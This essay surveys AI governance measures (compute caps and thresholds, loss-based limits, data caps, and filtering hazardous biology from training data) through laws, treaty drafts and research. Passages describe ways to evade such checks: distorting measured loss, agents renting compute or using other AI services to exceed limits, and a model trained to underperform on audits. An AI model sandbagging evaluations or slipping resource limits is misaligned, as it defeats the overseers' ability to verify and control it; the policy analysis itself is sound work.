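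Proposals for limiting compute differ in how they deal with better training methods. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into such methods. The draft also sets its compute limit below the level its drafters consider dangerous, and has an international body monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to keep up with any progress made despite the restriction. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the compute limit as methods improve. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁵ within about five years to keep its effect constant.

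*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, capabilities research takes 64%. The cap covers experiments on methods, the generation and filtering of data, training runs, and the AI systems that work on any of these, so it blocks most ways of getting around a limit on run size. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips, and an independent auditor would check the result. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) by a year. Classification is the hard part, since they concede that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities research.

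Another option is a deployment lag, which restricts which AI systems may do the research. A company could use only models that are at least, say, six months old. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the cap on research compute as similarly good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

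### Thresholds in law and caps in draft treaties

The main compute rules now in force are thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk.

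California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither law forbids training a larger model.

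So far, compute caps exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and finds compute figures in four of them: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's proposal, Miotti's plan, and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Further prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Post-training above 10²³ FLOP |
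| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Processing speed above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Processing speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the compute used in the largest known training run, so it would restrict only future models. MIRI's limit is 1/500 of the compute used in that run.

Substitution weakens a threshold less than it weakens a cap. A cap fails if even one developer achieves a dangerous ability with less compute, while a threshold only has to pick out most of the models that deserve a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds because compute correlates with ability and risk, regulators can measure it more easily than other inputs, and developers can estimate it before training begins. A threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford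 large runs. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be an initial filter, with each developer's obligations then based on evaluations of its model.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models outperform much larger old ones, and developers can raise performance through better data, distillation, or more compute for each answer after training. She expected fixed thresholds to miss risky models and recommended, among other things, thresholds that are updated as the field changes.

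Many later writers accept her facts but still support compute thresholds as a filter. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and asks for a mechanism to update it, since better methods could sharply reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps thresholds to screen models at the training stage, but points out that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference, the compute a model uses when it runs.

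Training compute is also becoming harder to define. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of it when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use large amounts of compute to generate synthetic data, run reward models and train models to reason, and regulators often don't count these uses.

As training methods improve, a given level of ability takes less compute, so a model with that ability can fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. This growth could overload regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

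Hooker's strongest comparisons are between models from different years. They are strong evidence against keeping the same compute limit in law for a decade, and against any cap meant to hold models to an absolute level of ability. They are weaker evidence against using compute to choose which of this year's models to examine, because among developers with similar methods, the one with more compute still gets the lower loss.

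### Limiting the loss itself

In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Unlike a compute cap, this approach limits a result of training and leaves developers free to choose the inputs. Suppose the limit is a loss of 1.960. Under the compute cap, better text worth a factor of 12 in compute lets a developer reach a loss of 1.909. Under the loss limit, the same text reduces the compute needed to reach 1.960 from 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²² FLOP, but the developer has to stop there, so the model gets no better at predicting text.

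*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki assumes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at predicting text, so loss should remain a useful yardstick even if AI takes over most of the research. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to around 0.68–0.70. He also expects the main ways of auditing a model's behaviour to get worse. Developers would therefore stop at a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning, and then set the next limit.

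One attraction of basing limits on loss is that loss reflects better methods. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

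The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on the capability measure Kaplan uses, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Ivanov draws a rough bound from the open models, whose scores kept rising at about half the usual pace when loss stayed the same. If leading closed models behave similarly, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, since companies that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system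 could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit.

Kaplan also objects that a company could raise its model's measured loss while barely reducing the model's ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Exaggerating the model's confidence would be a less obvious trick. Suppose a model chooses between two possible tokens, gives the likelier one a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.50. If the developer adjusts the output so that the likelier token always gets 94%, the loss rises to 0.61, although the model makes the same choices. An auditor could undo this by rescaling the probabilities, but might not find every such change. Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right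 from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models.

Loss per token is also not directly comparable between companies, because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this. Measuring loss per byte of a shared test text would remove most of the problem. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, as long as nobody sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues would rely on auditors who read the training programs and datasets and try to bring out any ability a company has hidden.

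Kaplan's last objection is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The convertibility argument applies here too, because a loss limit caps the result of pretraining, which is only one input to the finished model and which developers can partly replace with reinforcement learning. The added reinforcement learning might also be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces, and an exchange rate measured at equal ability would not reflect that danger.

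凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third relates to a broader plan from his company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human oversight.

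Companies waiting at a loss limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, as Lorica notes in a summary of Kaplan's post. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods could leak to others, or allow a sudden jump if a company broke the limit or everyone agreed to relax it. They still support the proposal, because a later jump does harm on balance only if it outweighs the time gained, and because the limits might last or loosen gradually. They would much prefer the proposal with a restriction on research into new pretraining methods, which would bring it close to the MIRI draft on this point.

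### From training runs to agents

Limits like these apply to developers. Someone might instead restrict the compute, money or information available to an AI agent, a model that pursues a task on its own with software tools. The scaling laws are of little use for predicting how well that would work, because they describe how a model changes during training, and an agent's parameters normally stay the same while it operates. More compute lets an agent reason for longer, make more attempts or run more copies of itself, but doesn't turn it into a model trained with more compute.

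How much an agent gains from repeated attempts depends on whether its answers can be checked, so no single curve covers all tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check the answers. Its chance of solving the problem is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with about 460. If nothing can check the answers, the same 460 attempts may produce a few right solutions that the agent can't tell from the wrong ones.

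Running more copies of an AI agent can matter more than making one agent smarter. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that as AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers across its economy. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China.

Limits designed for training can still allow a great deal of such work. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token. Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would therefore allow up to 500 million tokens a second, enough for 10 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. How much the copies would achieve depends on how well the work can be divided among them, and training curves don't measure that either.

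The premises of the convertibility argument also mean something different for an operating agent than for a developer. A developer replaces compute with better text or methods, at a rate that experiments can measure. An agent with money can rent more compute, buy information or pay people to do part of the work, and one with access to other AI services can have them run calculations that exceed its own compute limit. The rates of these exchanges depend on prices, security and other people's willingness to deal with the agent. Scaling laws don't include these factors, so a data or compute minimum from a training curve isn't evidence that an operating agent has one.

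The curves do apply if the agent trains a new model, since it then needs the same minimum compute as any developer with the same text and methods. The MIRI draft would regulate computing clusters starting at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, 16 of them would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But an agent that could obtain an existing model's weights would need only the time to copy them.

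## What the curves imply for a cap on data alone

A cap on data would limit how much text a developer may train on, without limiting compute. The developer could partly make up for the missing text by using more compute, which lowers the loss up to a point, though each further reduction takes more compute than the last. A cap on compute leaves less room for substitution, because more text of the same kind doesn't lower the loss at all when compute is capped.

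The 10²⁴ FLOP run from the compute-cap example uses 1.7 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.960. Suppose a regulator caps text at that amount but doesn't limit compute. By the refitted Chinchilla law, ever larger models can bring the loss down toward 1.887 in a single pass, though only an infinitely large model would reach it. With plentiful text, a developer would need 12 trillion tokens and 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that loss. The data cap therefore leaves room for an improvement that normally takes 56 times the compute.

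### Matching a run on more text

Suppose the cap allows U unique tokens, and the developer wants to match the loss of a run on 2U, 5U or 20U unique tokens. The table gives the compute this takes, as a multiple of the compute used in the run with more tokens.

| Method | Compared with | 2U | 5U | 20U | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, one pass (refitted Chinchilla law) | Compute-optimal run | 1.26 | 12 | Impossible | 7U |
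| Larger model and repeats (Muennighoff's formula) | Compute-optimal run | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 117U |
| Repeats, 250 million parameters (Lovelace's law) | Same model, fresh text | 1.01 | 1.6 | Impossible | 5U |
| Repeats, 252 million parameters (Chai and Xiong's measurements) | Same model, fresh text | 1.05 | Impossible | Impossible | 3.7U |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | Ordinary method | 1–2 | Near the limit | Impossible | 5.2U, estimated |
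| Copies from long runs (Mandal and colleagues) | nanochat | – | Possible | Not reached | 12.9U, measured |

Every method with a figure for 2U can make up for halving the text with about twice the compute or less. Capping text at half of what developers would otherwise use would therefore hardly hold them back.

At 5U, the estimates range from 10% more compute being enough to no amount being enough. Much of the spread comes from how each method accounts for overfitting. The row for Lovelace's law describes a model trained on 200 million unique tokens. Chai and Xiong's model is trained on a billion, but repeated data loses its value sooner.

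Only Muennighoff's formula predicts that 20U is reachable, with about 15 epochs and a model 2.4 times as large as the model it has to match. But the formula does not account for overfitting, so it overstates what larger models and repetition can do together. Mandal's method has come closest in practice, reaching 12.9U with at least 74 times the compute, and its gains were levelling off. A cap at a twentieth of the data would therefore probably hold against known methods.

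These multiples understate how much more compute the developer needs, because the run on more text is itself larger. A compute-optimal run on 5U takes 27 times the compute of one on U. Matching the 5U run in a single pass over U takes 12 times the compute of the 5U run, or more than 300 times that of the compute-optimal run on U. At this scale, the premise that developers can get enough compute to replace the missing data begins to fail.

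The best recipes also come from experiments on collections of 100 to 200 million tokens. The refitted law implies that the largest known training run would need about 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times as many as the larger collections contain, and nobody has tested the recipes at that scale. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from 21,345 training runs that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could go through a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss rose, which would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This result indicates how long such a model might keep improving, but not how much fresh text the repeats would replace.

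A cap on the quantity of training data would still let developers choose the best text. Patel and Han found that, in small runs, better text had the same benefit as using 12 times the compute. Under the refitted law, that is equivalent to training a model 3.6 times as large on 3.4 times as many tokens. A data cap would therefore become outdated as filters and training methods improve, much as a compute cap would.

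### The stock of public text

Developers already face a kind of data cap because the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

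Villalobos and colleagues start their estimate with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Assuming roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, they get a central figure of 510 trillion tokens. They judge that developers can use 10% to 40% of this without making models notably worse, then multiply by up to five because a model can train on the same text several times.

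The 300 trillion figure therefore measures effective data rather than unique tokens. If repetition added nothing for very large models, as Qin's law suggests, the stock would be up to five times smaller. But datasets grow about 2.4-fold a year in the forecast, so even that error would bring the date forward by less than two years.

By the same calculation, the whole stock of text is enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the largest known run. Over-training brings forward the forecast date for using up the text, to 2027 if developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as is optimal, and to 2025 if they train on 100 times as many.

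In an earlier forecast, from 2022, the group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised the forecast after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text does little harm at first. The supply of text was already naturally limited, but developers learned to get more out of it.

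Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, keeps the supply estimate of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and expects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. It estimates that datasets have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a factor of 3.7 for language models. The supply grows far more slowly. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so it grows by at most 20% a year, even if every page is new.

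Progress can continue for a while after the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues use a simple model that fixes the data at 300 trillion tokens, and find that larger AI models can deliver the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. That estimate agrees well with the factor of 56 above, since both come from Chinchilla-type laws.

### How developers look for more

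TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, which raised booksellers' sales fivefold within months. A million different books of 100,000 words each would total about 125 billion tokens, or a third of 1% of what the largest known run would need. Such purchases can improve a collection's quality but add little to its size.

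Others license or commission text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 78 data deals, including one worth over $250 million in which News Corp gives OpenAI access to its journalism for five years. Hiring people to write would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

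Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens. Villalobos's group calculates that using them would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. The group doubts that developers will use them, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and because competing companies control the platforms.

Images and video are another source, but their size in tokens depends on an arbitrary conversion. Villalobos and colleagues count about 30 tokens for each second of video and get a total of 1.35 quadrillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one to ten quadrillion. Neither figure shows whether a second of video teaches a language model as much as 30 tokens of text.

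The largest change has been toward data that models generate and a program can check. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempts. A cap on human text would barely limit this kind of training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that wherever a good simulator exists, the amount of data grows with compute.

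Copyright could limit training data much more than the size of the web does. The makers of the Pile, a popular text collection, took it offline after criticism over copyrighted books. A newer collection, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. It holds 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, compared with roughly 130 trillion in Common Crawl before filtering. A developer restricted to the Common Pile would have about an eighteenth of the text that the largest known run calls for, and almost every method in the table fails at that ratio. But the Common Pile doesn't contain all openly licensed text, and developers can also pay for licences.

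### One scarce kind of text among plenty of other text

A shortage often affects only one kind of text. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share holds for Common Crawl, the archive has about 1.7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. But a developer who wants a model that writes good Chinese can also train it on English.

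Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters in more than 2,000 runs, mixing a small amount of one kind of text into a practically unlimited supply of another. In the main experiments, they limited German to between 50 million and a billion tokens and filled the rest with English. Other experiments used French, Swahili, mathematics or scientific papers as the scarce text.

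The number of times the model sees the German text is

r = h × D / U

where h is the share of German in the training tokens, D the total number of training tokens and U the number of unique German tokens. For example, the smallest model trained on about 10 billion tokens and did best when 9.5% of them were German. With 50 million unique German tokens, it saw each one about 19 times. Across the experiments, the best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far more than the four epochs that developers often treat as the limit when they repeat a whole collection.

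Sedova and colleagues explain this with an effective-data formula that covers both languages:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_T

D_T is the effective amount of German, calculated as in Muennighoff's formula, and τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one. The German part levels off as the repeats lose their value, but the English part keeps growing because it is always fresh. The predicted loss *on German* then depends on this sum:

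L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h

The last term is a penalty that grows with the German share. In this law, fresh English data can partly replace missing German data, presumably because much of what a model learns about one language is useful in another.

English data couldn't replace all of the German data. At every model size, the best loss on German still fell steadily as unique German tokens rose from 50 million to a billion. The law also predicts larger models less reliably. A version that includes model size, fitted to the smaller models and applied to the largest, accounted for 65% of the weighted variation in the German results.

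Adding lower-quality text can help more than repeating the best text. Sedova's group ranked English web pages by quality and compared training on the best 1% with training on the best 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the best 1%, which required far more repetition, and 2.33 with the best 10%. Code can also replace some prose. Muennighoff's group found that repeating text and adding code can make up for cuts of up to 75% in the text budget.

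A cap on one kind of text is weaker than a cap on all text, at least as measured by loss, because a developer short of text in one language or subject can repeat what it has more often and add related material.

### Leaving a kind of content out

A rule could also exclude certain content without limiting the total amount of text. The exchange rate between compute and data is of little use for predicting the effects of such a rule, because repeating the remaining text can't supply a fact that it doesn't contain.

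O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that know ordinary biology but lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a public set of exam questions on related topics as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. A program first flagged every document with at least two terms from a list. In one version of the filter, a small language model then read some of the flagged documents and put back the innocuous ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

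They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, so the filtered models trained on the remaining text slightly more than once to reach the same token count. This repetition made up for the lost tokens but not the lost knowledge. When the test hid the answer choices and compared the probabilities the model gave them, filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

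The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. The group acknowledges that this is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good text on the subject than getting compute, since the stand-in questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

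Filtering training data fails when the model can look the information up. The filtered models did well on questions they could not answer from memory when they were given a passage containing the answer. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and access to the passages. What an AI agent's search tool can find therefore matters more than which text was excluded from its training.

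Filtering training data also seems to stop models from learning specific facts, but not from learning behaviour. Other groups removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text.

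A model may also infer some of what a filter removes. A chemist can often predict how a compound behaves from similar ones, and a model that reasons well might do the same, though nobody can work out the date of a treaty from other treaties. The filtered models were small by current standards and had no training in reasoning, so their lack of the filtered knowledge is weak evidence about what a leading model could reconstruct.

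Related text made up for missing text in Sedova's German experiments but not in O'Brien's biology experiments, probably because they measure different things. Average loss on German text depends mostly on grammar, common words and general knowledge, which other text can teach, while an exam question depends on one fact. A developer's model could therefore reach a low loss on a subject and still lack the few facts that a regulator worries about.

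The mixture results also show why an exclusion has to be nearly complete. If a filter misses 5% of the relevant documents and the developer repeats them 20 times, the model sees as many tokens on the subject as it would have without the filter. Repeats teach the model less than fresh text, and some facts will be missing, but the model sees the remaining facts many times. O'Brien's group also deliberately removed more than necessary so that fewer relevant documents would get through.

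### Counting unique tokens

To enforce a cap on the quantity of data, a regulator would have to define a unique token. With common tokenizers, a token covers anywhere from 2 to 5 bytes of text, so a cap of a trillion tokens could allow anywhere from 2 to 5 terabytes. Counting bytes would avoid this problem. It is also often unclear whether published figures include repeats, and Ni and colleagues warn that the token counts in developers' reports might not be strictly unique. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the unit itself varies by field, with AI researchers counting tokens, economists discussing datasets, and regulations dealing with individual records.

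Paraphrases are harder to count under a cap on data. In Kim's rewriting experiment, a generator wrote 32 versions of each document in a 200-million-token collection. If each version is as long as the original, the student had 6.6 billion tokens of distinct text, including the originals. But the most effective way of using the 32 versions was worth only 1.8 times the original text, so counting every distinct passage would overstate the student's effective data about eighteenfold.

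Counting only the human text would give 200 million tokens, but this would leave a loophole, because the generator had learned from trillions of tokens of other text. If the regulator also counted the generator's training text, any developer who used an existing model to write or even filter data might exceed the cap. Distillation poses a similar problem under a compute cap, but here there is no natural unit for how much text reached the new model through the old one.

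### Checking a data limit

Compute is easier to check than data because it takes a lot of equipment. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 58,000 chips busy for 100 days if each ran at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That many chips, and the electricity they use, are hard to hide. The 36 trillion tokens for the same run come to about 144 terabytes of plain text, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Anyone can copy the text without removing the original.

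A regulator can't work out how much unique text a model was trained on from the training compute alone. If the regulator also knows the size of the model, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives the number of tokens processed, but ten passes over one trillion tokens take the same compute as one pass over ten trillion. The regulator would have to inspect the dataset and have some assurance that the developer trained only on that dataset.

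Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in the market for data, in which a buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but anyone who can examine it can also copy it. They add that inspection doesn't settle whether the seller had the right to the text. The risk of copying would also give a developer reason to keep inspectors away from a collection that took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to assemble. A data limit would therefore probably need secure facilities where auditors can run tests on the text without taking it away.

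One advantage of excluding a subject from the training data, rather than capping the quantity of data, is that a regulator can also check compliance by testing the finished model. If the model can't answer questions on the excluded subject, even after further training, it probably didn't learn much about it. Testing can't show how many unique tokens a model was trained on, because a better method can reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

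However, the questions must be hard to answer without the knowledge they test. On the public biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A developer could also train a model to answer badly on purpose, so an auditor would need access to the model's parameters to try to recover the knowledge.
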